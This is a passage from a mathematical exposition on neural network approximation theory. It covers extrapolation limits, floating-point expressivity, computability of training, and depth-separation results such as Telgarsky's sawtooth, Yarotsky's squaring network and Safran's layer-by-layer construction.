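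### Inputs outside the region and targets with jumps

A one-input ReLU network eventually continues as a straight line, which can soon be far from the target outside the compact set. For example, a network that joins the values of x² at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 with straight lines has an error of at most 0.0025 between 0 and 1. Beyond x = 1, it continues with the slope of its last piece, 1.9, so at x = 10 it outputs 18.1 instead of 100.

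A ReLU network with any number of inputs and layers also eventually becomes affine along every ray from the origin. Along a ray, the weighted sum of each neuron in the first hidden layer changes sign at most once, so far enough out, each neuron's output is either zero or affine in the distance travelled. The same argument then applies to each later layer. A shallow sigmoid network levels off to a constant instead.

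Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, give the example of a function that returns x when a second input y is 0 and 2x when y is 1. A ReLU network can compute this function when x is between 0 and 1, but not when x can be any real number. The output must rise by x as y goes from 0 to 1, and a ReLU network cannot do that for all x because its Lipschitz constant is finite.

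The theorem does not cover targets that jump from one label to another, which classification often calls for. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a second theorem of Cybenko's for targets that take finitely many values. It gives a shallow network that is within ε of the target everywhere except on a set of volume at most ε. For example, the first binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and two ReLU neurons can approximate it with a steep ramp of width ε. But a set of small volume can still contain most of the inputs the network is used on. If most inputs lie very close to 1/2, the ramp may be wrong on most of them.

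### Rounded arithmetic

The theorem assumes exact real numbers. Computers store weights and intermediate results as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. This can break a construction that is correct on paper. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, discuss the network

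½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)],

which in exact arithmetic returns the smaller of x and y. In 32-bit arithmetic with x = 1 and y = 10⁻⁹, both x + y and x − y round to 1, so the network returns 0. That error is tiny, but other constructions multiply intermediate results by numbers so large that they exceed the format's range.

Rounding also limits how small the error can be. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.5 apart, so no 16-bit network can come closer than 0.2 to a target value of 1,000.2. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) allows for this unavoidable error in its definition of universal approximation.

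Beyond that floor, finite precision helps expressivity. Hwang and colleagues prove that for any target function whose inputs each lie between −1 and 1, continuous or not, some network outputs the correctly rounded value at every floating-point input. This is possible because there are finitely many inputs, so the network only has to reproduce a table. But there are about two billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between −1 and 1, so a table for ten inputs has roughly 10⁹³ entries, and for most such tables a network needs about as much storage as the table itself.

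Real hardware may add numbers in any order and compute activation functions slightly inaccurately. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both and shows that, for most common activations, three hidden layers are enough to represent every function exactly on a very wide range of floating-point inputs.

In floating-point arithmetic, the classical condition that the activation not be a polynomial is neither necessary nor sufficient for universality. The identity σ(t) = t gives only affine functions in exact arithmetic, but it is universal in floating-point arithmetic because rounding makes the weighted sums slightly nonlinear. The cosine is universal in exact arithmetic, but its rounded version is not, because no neuron in the first layer can distinguish 0 from the smallest positive number. A weight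 large enough to separate them would overflow at the largest inputs. With a smaller weight, rounding preserves the difference only when the weighted sum is near 0, where the cosine is so flat that both values round to 1.

A network's computed gradients also need not correspond to its values. Software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which multiplies together the derivatives of a network's individual steps. In *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) construct networks that match almost any table of values while automatic differentiation returns almost any chosen gradients with respect to the input, such as zero everywhere. These networks are designed to exploit rounding, so they are poor evidence of how trained networks behave.

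### Whether an algorithm can produce the network

A function is computable if some program can turn ever more precise approximations of x into ever more precise approximations of f(x). *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) notes that every computable function on the interval from −1 to 1 is continuous. But some continuous functions are not computable, such as a constant function whose value has digits that no program can list. For each tolerance ε, a network with little more than a bias within ε of that value approximates the function, yet no program can take an arbitrary ε and return a suitable bias.

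Two positive results apply to computable targets. Bournez and colleagues construct a single ReLU network that can approximate every continuous function on the unit cube if it is applied repeatedly to its own output. The network also takes as input a number whose digits encode the target, and this number is computable exactly when the target is. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) shows that if a non-recursive program computes the target to accuracy ε, a network with roughly as many neurons as the program has elementary steps reaches a comparable accuracy, provided the network's activation is not piecewise linear. Targets with short programs therefore avoid the curse of dimensionality, although the networks may need many layers.

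*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves that for every learning algorithm and every number of examples, there is a network whose function the algorithm fails to recover exactly, whichever examples it receives. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss of a certain shallow network. This second result concerns the network's weights, not the function it computes.

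Both results depend on requiring exactness. Boche and colleagues show that an algorithm can fit the training examples to within any fixed tolerance, and that the obstacle largely disappears when numbers come from a discrete grid, as they do on a computer. The results limit what can be guaranteed about training, but they do not explain why it succeeds or fails in practice.

### The claim that a network can learn any function

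Petersen and Zech write that sufficiently large and complex neural networks can approximate "almost every sensible input-output relationship". The theorem is often misstated as the claim that a network "can learn any function". "Any" is too broad, but "learn" is the more serious mistake, because a network can represent functions that no method could learn from a realistic number of examples.

Suppose someone tosses a coin to assign 0 or 1 to each of the 2³⁰ possible lists of 30 binary inputs. A shallow ReLU network can reproduce this table exactly. The weights 1, 2, 4 and so on turn each list into a different whole number, and about a billion neurons can then form a piecewise linear function that gives the correct output at every number. But a learner that has seen only a million entries of the table will be right about half the time on the rest, whatever its architecture or training method,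 because those entries contain no information about the others.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) responds to the argument that a large enough network can represent intelligent behaviour if that behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs. It accepts that representational capacity is not the bottleneck, but objects that the universal approximation theorem does not show that training on finite data will find the right weights, and that the argument presupposes a stable function to approximate. Both objections are right about the limits of what the theorem proves, though neither is evidence that training fails on any particular task.

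## How can stacking layers replace exponentially many neurons?

In a single hidden layer, each breakpoint requires its own neuron, but one second-layer neuron applied to the hat function can add two. Repeatedly composing the hat with itself makes the number of breakpoints grow exponentially with depth.

### Folding the interval

The hat g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) maps the left half of the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole interval, and maps the right half onto it again in reverse. As x goes from 0 to 1, any function applied after the hat therefore runs through its whole graph on that interval twice, first forwards and then backwards.

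Let gₖ be the composition of k copies of the hat. The hat has two straight pieces, and each further composition doubles the number, so gₖ is a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces of length 2⁻ᵏ. It has 2ᵏ⁻¹ teeth, although Mukherjee, Talukdar and Zhao all give the number as 2ᵏ. Each copy of the hat takes one hidden layer of two neurons, because the next layer can use the weighted sum of those neurons as its input. The whole sawtooth therefore takes 2k neurons, or 20 for the 1,024 pieces of g₁₀. Matus Telgarsky used this function to compare deep and shallow networks in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015).

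### How many pieces a network can have

With one input, a ReLU network with L hidden layers of width w has at most (w + 1)ᴸ affine pieces. The first hidden layer has at most w breakpoints, which cut the line into at most w + 1 intervals where all its outputs are affine. On any one of these intervals, the weighted sum entering a second-layer neuron is affine too, so it changes sign at most once. The w neurons of the second layer therefore cut each interval into at most w + 1 smaller ones. Every further layer multiplies the count by at most w + 1, and the output layer adds no breakpoints. If the widths differ, the bound is (w₁ + 1)(w₂ + 1)…(w_L + 1).

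A shallow network needs at least 1,023 neurons to compute g₁₀, and 1,024 are enough. A network with two hidden layers can compute g₁₀ by composing g₅ with itself. Each g₅ has 32 pieces and takes 32 neurons in one layer, so 64 neurons are enough, and counting pieces shows that at least 62 are needed. The table gives the number of neurons this kind of composition uses at other depths.

| Hidden layers | Neurons for g₁₀ (1,024 pieces) | Neurons for g₃₀ (about a billion pieces) |
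|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 2 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 32 | 3,072 |
| 5 | 20 | 320 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 30 | | 60 |

Going from one hidden layer to ten saves 1,004 neurons for g₁₀, and the second layer accounts for 960 of them. Layers beyond the fifth save no more neurons. The number of weights and biases falls from 3,073 with one layer to 1,153 with two and 61 with ten, so the second layer accounts for about 64% of that reduction.

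Adding a second hidden layer reduces the number of neurons needed to roughly twice its square root, which is still exponential. For g₁₀₀, two hidden layers need about 2 × 10¹⁵ neurons, while a hundred layers need 200 in total.

### From too few pieces to a large error

A network with too few pieces cannot equal the sawtooth gₖ or even come close to it. The proof that it cannot come close uses a horizontal line at height 1/2, which gₖ crosses once in the middle of each piece. Between crossings, gₖ forms triangles with the line, alternately above and below it, each with height 1/2, base 2⁻ᵏ and area 2⁻ᵏ/4. There are 2ᵏ − 1 full triangles, plus half a triangle at each end of the interval.

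A network N with P straight pieces changes sides of the line at most P times, because each piece crosses the line at most once. We can group the triangles into 2^(k−1) − 1 neighbouring pairs, each with one triangle above the line and one below. If N does not change sides within a pair, it is on the wrong side of the line for one of the two triangles, and the area between N and gₖ there is at least that triangle's area.

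At most P pairs can avoid this. If P is less than 2^(k−2), a quarter of the sawtooth's own number of pieces, then at least 2^(k−2) pairs remain, and

average of |N(x) − gₖ(x)| ≥ 2^(k−2) · 2⁻ᵏ/4 = 1/16.

The constant function 1/2 has an average gap of 1/4. For the squared gap, the same argument gives at least 1/48, compared with 1/12 for the constant. The error of a network with too few pieces is therefore at least a quarter of the constant's. For g₁₀, this bound applies to every shallow network with up to 254 neurons.

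### Telgarsky's theorem

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used an argument of this kind to prove a separation at every depth. For every whole number k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons computes a function that differs by at least 1/64, on average over the unit cube, from the function computed by any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ neurons. The deeper network's function is the sawtooth with k³ + 4 compositions, applied to the first input only. Each composition uses three neurons in two layers because Telgarsky puts an extra ReLU around each hat and counts the output node as a layer.

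Telgarsky's theorem uses k³ layers, though some accounts give k². It has k³ because it covers many shallower models besides ReLU networks, including networks whose neurons compute piecewise polynomials. Composing polynomials multiplies their degrees, and a polynomial of high degree can cross the line at 1/2 many times, so the bound on crossings for these models is about 2^(k³). For ReLU networks alone, the bound is about 2^(k²), so a sawtooth with about k² compositions is enough. Zhao proves this narrower version, with an average gap of at least 1/32.

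*A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) keeps the k³ layers and instead raises the lower bound on the number of neurons in shallower ReLU networks from order 2ᵏ to order 2^(k²). Counting linear pieces gives the same result, because k hidden layers of width w can produce 2^(k³) pieces only if w + 1 is at least 2^(k²).

The k³ version guarantees that the deep network is smaller only once k reaches 13, when it has 4,402 layers. At k = 12, the deep network has 5,196 neurons and the theorem rules out shallower networks with up to 4,096, so the deep network might still be larger. Counting pieces gives a stronger separation for ReLU networks. The sawtooth g₁₀₂ takes 204 neurons in 102 hidden layers, while a network with ten hidden layers needs at least 10,230 neurons to bring its average gap from the sawtooth below 1/16.

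These targets are extremely steep, since gₖ has slopes of ±2ᵏ. Dividing gₖ by 2ᵏ to make it less steep leaves a function so close to zero that a constant approximates it to within 2^(−k−1). Computers also can't evaluate the steepest targets accurately in 32-bit arithmetic, where all inputs between 1/2 and 1 are multiples of 2⁻²⁴, because g₂₅ and all later sawtooths equal exactly 0 at those inputs. The theorem shows what is possible in exact arithmetic, but the functions that networks have to learn probably don't vary this fast.

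### Squaring a number at equal error

The sawtooth also gives an exponential saving for the smooth and gentle function x². Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed that on the interval from 0 to 1

x² = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − g₃(x)/64 − …,

where the j-th sawtooth is divided by 4ʲ.

The formula comes from joining points on the curve x² with straight lines. Let fⱼ be the function that does this at 2ʲ + 1 evenly spaced points, so f₀(x) = x. On a piece of length h, the line lies above x² by h²/4 at the midpoint. The pieces of fⱼ₋₁ have length 2^(−(j−1)), and fⱼ splits each one in half. This lowers the function by 4⁻ʲ at each old midpoint and leaves it unchanged at the old points, and the change is linear in between, so the amount subtracted is gⱼ/4ʲ. After m terms the pieces have length 2⁻ᵐ, and the uniform error is 2^(−2m−2).

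For x = 0.3, the first four sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing them by 4, 16, 64 and 256 and subtracting the results from x in turn gives 0.15, 0.10, 0.09375 and 0.090625, while the true square is 0.09.

A deep network can compute g₁, g₂, g₃, … in successive layers, using two neurons for each. From the second layer on, a third neuron carries the running total fⱼ, which ReLU leaves unchanged because the total is never negative. This takes 3m − 1 neurons in m hidden layers. Jiao and colleagues give a slightly looser count of up to five neurons per layer.

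A deep network with nine compositions and 26 neurons can reach an error of one in a million, while a shallow network needs at least 353 neurons.

| Uniform error | One hidden layer, at least | Two hidden layers, enough | Yarotsky's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 3 | 5 | 8 neurons in 3 layers |
| 10⁻³ | 11 | 9 | 11 neurons in 4 layers |
| 10⁻⁴ | 35 | 13 | 17 neurons in 6 layers |
| 10⁻⁶ | 353 | 39 | 26 neurons in 9 layers |
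| 10⁻¹² | 353,553 | 1,191 | 56 neurons in 19 layers |

At an error of 10⁻², the shallow network is the smallest, since four neurons are enough. The many-layered network is clearly smaller only at accuracies that few neural network applications need.

The two-layer figures come from cutting the interval into n equal pieces. On a piece from a to b, the straight line lies above x² by (x − a)(b − x), which is the same parabola on every piece. A first layer of n neurons can therefore fold all the pieces onto one another with an n-piece sawtooth. In the second layer, n neurons approximate the parabola once for all the pieces, and one more passes the straight lines to the output. With a constant shift to centre the error, these 2n + 1 neurons reach an error of 1/(8n⁴).

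At any fixed depth, the number of neurons needed still grows as a power of 1/ε. Yarotsky proved that for any twice continuously differentiable function that is not affine, a ReLU network with H hidden layers needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2H)) neurons to approximate it within ε. The same rate follows from counting linear pieces, since a curved target needs about 1/√ε pieces and H layers of width w provide at most (w + 1)ᴴ.

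The saving also holds without steep slopes or large weights. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) builds the same approximation with every weight and bias at most 1 in size. Each layer folds the sawtooth and shrinks it by a factor of four, so the network directly produces gⱼ/4ʲ, whose slope is only 2⁻ʲ.

### From squares to products and polynomials

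As with shallow networks, two squares give a product. For x and y between 0 and 1,

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − (|x − y|/2)².

Three neurons in a first layer compute x + y and |x − y|. Two squaring networks side by side then square half of each, and the difference between their outputs approximates xy. With m compositions, each squaring network overestimates by at most 2^(−2m−2), so the error in the difference is no larger than that. With nine compositions, 55 neurons in ten hidden layers multiply two numbers to within one millionth. Yarotsky uses a similar identity with three squares.

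Repeated multiplication then gives powers and polynomials. *Neural Network Approximation* shows that ReLU networks of width d + 3 can approximate any product of powers of d inputs. The number of layers needed is proportional to the total degree minus one, multiplied by the number of sawtooth steps. With one more neuron per layer, the network can compute the terms of a polynomial one after another and add them up as it goes.

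Multiplication also lets ReLU networks benefit from a target's higher derivatives, which help little with only one hidden layer. Yarotsky divides the cube into cells, approximates the target with a polynomial in each cell, and has the network multiply each polynomial by a piecewise-linear bump that is zero away from its cell. For targets with d inputs and s bounded derivatives, on the order of log(1/ε) layers and ε^(−d/s) log(1/ε) neurons are enough to reach error ε. Shallow networks with smooth activations already achieve this rate, apart from the logarithm. Depth therefore makes up for a weakness of ReLU here but doesn't remove the exponential dependence on d.

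### Multiplying many numbers

With a smooth activation such as the sigmoid, four neurons in one hidden layer can multiply two numbers. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, use the combination

[σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)] / (4σ″(0)) ≈ uv.

The constant and linear terms of σ cancel, and the quadratic terms leave 4uv times σ″(0). If σ″(0) is zero, as it is for the sigmoid, a bias moves the neurons to a point where the second derivative is nonzero. The approximation is good when u and v are small, so the network first multiplies both by a small number h and then divides the result by h². For σ(t) = eᵗ, u = v = 1 and h = 0.1, this gives 1.0033. With h = 0.01, the error is a hundred times smaller. Four neurons are enough for every tolerance, which is impossible with ReLU, but the output weights grow like 1/h².

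To multiply n numbers, a deep network can arrange these gates in a tree, multiplying pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. That takes n − 1 gates, or about 4n neurons. Lin and colleagues prove that a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ neurons, one for each way of putting plus and minus signs in front of the inputs.

"Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?" gives the example of multiplying 32 numbers, with "4n = 160 neurons" for a deep network and 2³² = 4,294,967,296 for a network with one hidden layer. The 160 should be 128, since n is 32. A tree that multiplies the numbers in pairs needs slightly fewer neurons. It has 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 multiplication gates of four neurons each, or 124 neurons in five hidden layers.

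The figure of 2ⁿ depends on an unusual notion of error. Lin and colleagues require the network's Taylor expansion in powers of the inputs, taken around 0, to match the product exactly in every term up to degree n. Rescaling the inputs and output then makes the uniform error as small as desired. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, proved the same count for uniform error, again for smooth activations, when a fixed number of neurons must be enough for any error tolerance, however small. With fewer than 2ⁿ neurons, the error therefore cannot fall below some positive level, which the theorem does not specify.

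At a coarse tolerance the exponential cost can vanish. For numbers between 0 and 1, take

N(x) = 0.184 + ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − n + 1).

Let s be the sum of the differences 1 − xᵢ. The product always lies between max(0, 1 − s) and e⁻ˢ, which are never more than 0.368 apart. This single-neuron network therefore has a uniform error of at most about 0.184, whether it multiplies 32 numbers or a million. The gap between 2ⁿ and 4n neurons applies at very high accuracy, and quoting it without saying how error is defined makes multiplication look harder for shallow networks than the theorem shows.

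For depths between one hidden layer and a full tree, Rolnick and Tegmark multiply the inputs in larger groups, using 2ᵇ neurons for each group of b numbers. For 32 numbers, two hidden layers can multiply eight groups of four and then the eight results, which takes 8 × 16 + 256 = 384 neurons. Three hidden layers need 144, and the full tree needs 124. One hidden layer needs over four billion, so nearly all the saving comes from adding the second layer, as with the sawtooth.

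In general, the number of neurons needed with k hidden layers of this kind grows roughly like 2 to the power n^(1/k). Rolnick and Tegmark conjecture that no arrangement does much better, but they prove a lower bound only for one hidden layer. They also trained networks of various depths and widths to multiply 20 numbers, and the error fell at about the sizes their formula predicts. This is weak evidence for the conjecture, because training can fail to find good weights even when they exist.

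The gap between shallow and deep networks is smaller for powers of a single number. A shallow network with a suitable smooth activation needs 1,001 neurons to approximate x¹⁰⁰⁰ arbitrarily well, while Rolnick and Tegmark's deep network needs at most 70, because it squares x repeatedly and multiplies together the powers that make up x¹⁰⁰⁰.

Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, find a similar dependence on accuracy when each input is 0 or 1. Their function has one input for each of the first n primes and multiplies the square roots of the primes whose input is 1. A ReLU network of constant width can compute it exactly with about n layers. A network with d layers of width w can compute it exactly only if wᵈ is at least of order 2ⁿ.

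The proof counts paths through the network, whereas Telgarsky counts pieces. A path's weight is the product of the weights along it, and for any binary input, the output is a sum of some of these path weights. There are about wᵈ paths. The 2ⁿ possible outputs are linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that none is a sum of rational multiples of the others. Producing 2ⁿ independent sums requires at least 2ⁿ path weights.

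Approximating the same product takes far fewer neurons than computing it exactly. Krishnan and Mossel cite a known result on circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A circuit with a constant number of layers and polynomially many gates gives the first N binary digits of the product, and two ReLU neurons can replace each gate. The exponential lower bound therefore comes from requiring infinitely many correct digits.

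### Regions with several inputs

When a ReLU network has several inputs, its linear pieces are usually called linear regions. Montúfar and colleagues' *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) extends the folding argument to this case. With d inputs and n neurons in every hidden layer, each layer can use n/d neurons to fold each input direction into n/d pieces. This divides a cube into (n/d)ᵈ smaller cubes and maps each one onto the whole cube, so the function computed by the later layers is repeated in every smaller cube.

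In a network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of eight neurons, each layer can fold the square into 4 × 4 = 16 copies. After nine layers there are 16⁹, or about 69 billion, copies, and the last layer can divide each copy into 37 regions, giving about 2.5 trillion regions. A shallow network with 80 neurons divides the plane with 80 lines, which make at most 3,241 regions. An earlier bound by Pascanu and colleagues, which *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) restates, guarantees only a factor of 4 per layer here instead of 16.

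These figures describe the best case, with weights chosen to fold the input perfectly, and trained networks can have far fewer regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tightened the upper limits on the number of regions and compared them with exact counts for trained networks with 22 hidden neurons.

A network with many regions also can't necessarily shape each one separately. The ten-layer network for g₁₀ has 1,024 pieces but only 61 weights and biases, so changing one weight changes many pieces at once. A shallow network with 1,024 neurons can move each breakpoint and set each change of slope independently. The deep network needs fewer neurons for the sawtooth because all the teeth are alike, and for x² because the same correction recurs on every piece at a smaller scale.

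## Can a single extra layer save exponentially many neurons?

A second hidden layer saves most of the neurons in a sawtooth, but with any fixed number of layers, the number of neurons still grows exponentially with the number of compositions. A separate question is whether adding one layer to a fixed number H of hidden layers can turn exponential growth into polynomial growth. Showing that it can requires a family of target functions whose number of inputs, d, increases. Networks with H + 1 hidden layers must be able to approximate these functions with polynomial width, such as d⁴, while networks with H hidden layers need exponential width, such as 2ᵈ.

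Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found such targets for H = 1 in 2016. For larger H, nobody had an example for another decade, even when several extra layers were allowed. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, then proved that such targets exist for every H, though only with enormous inputs or slopes.

### Targets that depend on distance

A radial target function depends only on the distance |x| from the origin, so it varies equally in every direction, while a neuron in the first hidden layer varies in only one. Two hidden layers suit such a target well because the first can approximate the squares x₁², …, x_d² by piecewise linear interpolation. The sum of these approximations is roughly |x|², so the second layer only has to approximate a function of that sum.

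Eldan and Shamir's target is approximately radial and oscillates as |x| grows. Their proof, like Barron's, splits functions into waves. It represents each wave by a point ω in space, which encodes the wave's direction and frequency. The waves that make up a single neuron all vary in the neuron's direction, so their points lie on one line through the origin. The waves that make up a radial target are spread evenly over all directions.

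The average error also depends on how likely each input is, and Eldan and Shamir chose the input distribution to suit this picture. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, 2026) describes its density as the square of the Fourier transform of a function that equals 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. Measuring the average squared error under this density has the same effect as smearing every point ω over a ball of fixed radius, so each neuron's line becomes a tube, and a network with m neurons covers only m tubes.

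In high dimensions, a tube covers a tiny share of the directions. With 100 inputs, it covers less than one part in 10³⁰ of them at a frequency twice the tube's radius. Even the tubes of a trillion neurons would leave out almost all of the target's waves at that frequency. Larger weights make a neuron's waves stronger but keep them in the same tube, so the exponential lower bound holds for weights of any size.

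The drawback is that the inputs are heavy-tailed. A ball has a sharp edge, so its Fourier transform decays slowly, and the probability of an input beyond distance R falls only as a power of R. We cannot discard the distant inputs because, as Safran points out, a ReLU network with unrestricted weights can grow arbitrarily fast far from the origin, so its whole error might come from those inputs.

In 2017, Amit Daniely proved a separation between one and two hidden layers for bounded inputs. Each input is a pair of points x and x′ on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the target is sin(πd³ x·x′). The target again depends on one number, x·x′, which a first hidden layer can approximate by writing each product in the sum as a difference of two squares. Two hidden layers can reach any fixed accuracy with width polynomial in d, but one hidden layer with weights at most exponential in d needs a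 width that grows like 2 to the power of a constant times d log d.

### Gaussian inputs

Both of these distributions are unusual. A more familiar choice is the standard Gaussian distribution, which draws each of the d inputs independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For this distribution and even d, Bortolotto and colleagues prove a separation with the target

F(x) = sin(4π√d |x|²).

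Under Gaussian inputs, |x|² averages d and is typically within √(2d) of it. For d = 100, that range is about 86 to 114. The sine completes one wave each time |x|² rises by 0.05, so it completes about 570 waves over that range. At a typical input, the slope of F reaches about 8πd, or 2,500 for d = 100. That is steep, but the slope grows only in proportion to the input dimension d.

Suppose M is a bound on the root-mean-square output of each neuron in a shallow network, after multiplication by its output weight. There is a constant c such that, for all large enough d, a shallow network needs at least

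(c/4M) · 2^(d/4)

neurons to bring the average squared error down to c²/2. If the weights and biases are at most of order d, then M is at most of order d², so the width still has to grow exponentially. Two hidden layers reach a root-mean-square error of ε with weights of the same order and a width of order d^(5/2)(d + log(1/ε))/ε, by computing |x|² first and the sine second.

The proof of the lower bound uses Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t. When t is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different ones averages to zero. We can write any function with a finite mean square as a sum of parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, where each part is a combination of products of Hermite polynomials in the separate inputs. The mean squares of the parts add up to the mean square of the function.

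For a neuron with direction v, the part of degree n is a multiple of the n-th Hermite polynomial applied to v·x. Only its radial component can help to match a radial target, and we get that component by averaging over all rotations. If n is odd, the average is zero. If n is even, it has a mean square Kₙ times that of the original part, where

Kₙ = [1 · 3 · 5 ⋯ (n − 1)] / [d(d + 2)(d + 4) ⋯ (d + n − 2)].

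This is also the average of v₁ⁿ when v is a random unit vector. In high dimensions, v₁ is usually small, and raising it to a high power makes it far smaller, so Kₙ is exponentially small when n is comparable to d.

The target F has a fixed share of its mean square in degrees d and above. A radial polynomial of degree less than d is a polynomial in |x|² of degree less than d/2, so it changes sign fewer than d/2 times as |x|² increases. The sine goes through more than 5d waves over the typical range, so the polynomial has the wrong sign on many of them and cannot approximate F closely. Each neuron contributes very little to matching the part of F in degrees d and above.

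Bortolotto and colleagues use the estimate K_d ≤ 2^(−d/2), which gives the factor 2^(d/4). But K_d equals exactly 2^(1−d) by their product formula, which for d = 4 gives (1 · 3)/(4 · 6) = 1/8. With the exact value, the same proof gives the larger factor 2^((d−1)/2). At d = 100, this raises the exponential factor from 34 million to about 8 × 10¹⁴.

The proof gives a lower bound on the combined size of the neurons' outputs, so it limits the number of neurons only if the weights are restricted. Without that restriction, a few neurons with exponentially large outputs that nearly cancel could satisfy the bound. Eldan and Shamir's proof needs no such restriction because its tubes depend only on the neurons' directions.

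Another theorem by Safran and colleagues separates one hidden layer from two on a ball of radius 1, using a target whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded as d grows. It holds for all commonly used activations. The table compares the conditions of the separations between one and two hidden layers, including the H = 1 case of Safran's theorem.

| Result | Inputs | Weights of the shallow network |
|---|---|---|
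| Eldan and Shamir | unbounded, heavy-tailed | any |
| Daniely | pairs of points on a sphere | at most exponential in d |
| Safran and colleagues | ball of radius 1 | at most exponential in d |
| Bortolotto and colleagues | Gaussian | less than exponential in d |
| Safran | small regions very far from the origin | any |

The input distribution matters a great deal. Safran cites a 2021 theorem by Hsu and colleagues showing that, when inputs are spread evenly over the cube with sides from −1 to 1, a shallow network of polynomial width can approximate every target with a fixed Lipschitz constant to any fixed accuracy. An exponential gap at fixed accuracy on this cube would therefore need a target that gets steeper as d grows.

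### An exponential saving at every depth

These proofs all use the fact that a neuron in the first hidden layer varies in only one direction. They do not extend to larger H because a neuron in the second hidden layer can vary in many directions. Safran's proof instead removes one hidden layer at a time.

His theorem covers every H ≥ 1 and every d ≥ 2. It gives a target with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant 1, together with a distribution of inputs, for which

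- a network with H + 1 hidden layers and width at most Cd⁴ computes the target exactly, where C is a constant that depends on neither d nor H;
- every network with H hidden layers and width at most 2ᵈ/(2dH) has an average squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights.

Safran's depth k counts the output layer, so H = k − 1 and the width in his notation is 2ᵈ/(2d(k − 1)). For d = 40 and k = 3, which compares two hidden layers with three, this width is 2⁴⁰/160, or about 6.9 billion neurons per layer. The polynomial Cd⁴ is 2.56 million times C. The theorem does not specify C, but the smallest constants the proof allows give a width of about 29 million. With these constants, the network with three hidden layers is guaranteed to be narrower for 31 or more inputs.

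#### Copying a function with one hidden layer

The construction starts with the tent function h₀(u) = 1 − |u₁| on the cube of points u whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. A network with no hidden layers computes an affine function, and the best affine approximation to the tent is the constant 1/2, with an average squared error of 1/12.

Next we put a tiny copy of the tent at each of the 2ᵈ points whose coordinates are each 1/2 or −1/2. One hidden layer can do this by mapping the tiny cube around each point onto the full-size cube. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate round that coordinate to the nearer of 1/2 and −1/2, provided it is not too close to 0. Subtracting the rounded value from the original gives the position relative to the center of the tiny cube, and dividing by the tiny cube's half-width r scales it to full size.

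For example, if r = 0.01 and the input is (0.503, −0.492), the nearest corner is (0.5, −0.5) and the difference is (0.003, 0.008). Dividing by r gives u = (0.3, 0.8), where the tent has height 0.7. Because the same neurons compute the tent at every corner, the network produces exponentially many copies of it without needing exponentially many neurons.

A shallow network can still compute this function with six neurons. The tent depends only on u₁, so all the copies together depend only on x₁ and form two tents, at x₁ = 1/2 and x₁ = −1/2. In d dimensions, a neuron's breakpoint is a hyperplane, a flat boundary of dimension d − 1. The hyperplane x₁ = 1/2 passes through half of the cube's corners, so a single neuron can put a breakpoint in half of the copies.

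#### Moving the corners out of line

Safran therefore shifts every corner slightly, so that no hyperplane contains more than d of the shifted corners. In three dimensions, the plane through each face of a cube contains four corners. After the shifts, a plane through any three corners misses all the others.

The network has to undo these 2ᵈ shifts with few neurons. Safran picks on the order of d³ random subsets of the coordinates. For each subset, 2d neurons output 1 if an even number of its coordinates are negative and −1 if an odd number are. Each corner therefore has a list of signs, one per subset. The lists for any d + 1 different corners are linearly independent, so adding up the signs with small, well-chosen coefficients gives shifts that break every alignment. The total width is of order d⁴.

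The outputs of these neurons don't change within a tiny cube, so all points in the cube move together and the copy keeps its shape. If the corner (0.5, −0.5) moves to (0.503, −0.498), the network first subtracts the shift (0.003, 0.002) from the input (0.506, −0.490), which returns it to (0.503, −0.492), and then continues the calculation as before. All this happens in the same hidden layer as the rounding, because both act directly on x.

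A hyperplane can cut through a tiny cube without passing through its centre, so the cubes must be small enough that no hyperplane meets d + 1 of them. Any d + 1 shifted corners form a simplex, the d-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, with positive volume. If a hyperplane met d + 1 of the cubes, we could move each of their corners onto it by changing each coordinate by at most r, and the simplex would then have zero volume. When r is small enough, such moves change the volume by less than its original value, so this cannot happen, and every hyperplane meets at most d of the 2ᵈ cubes.

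#### Removing the first layer

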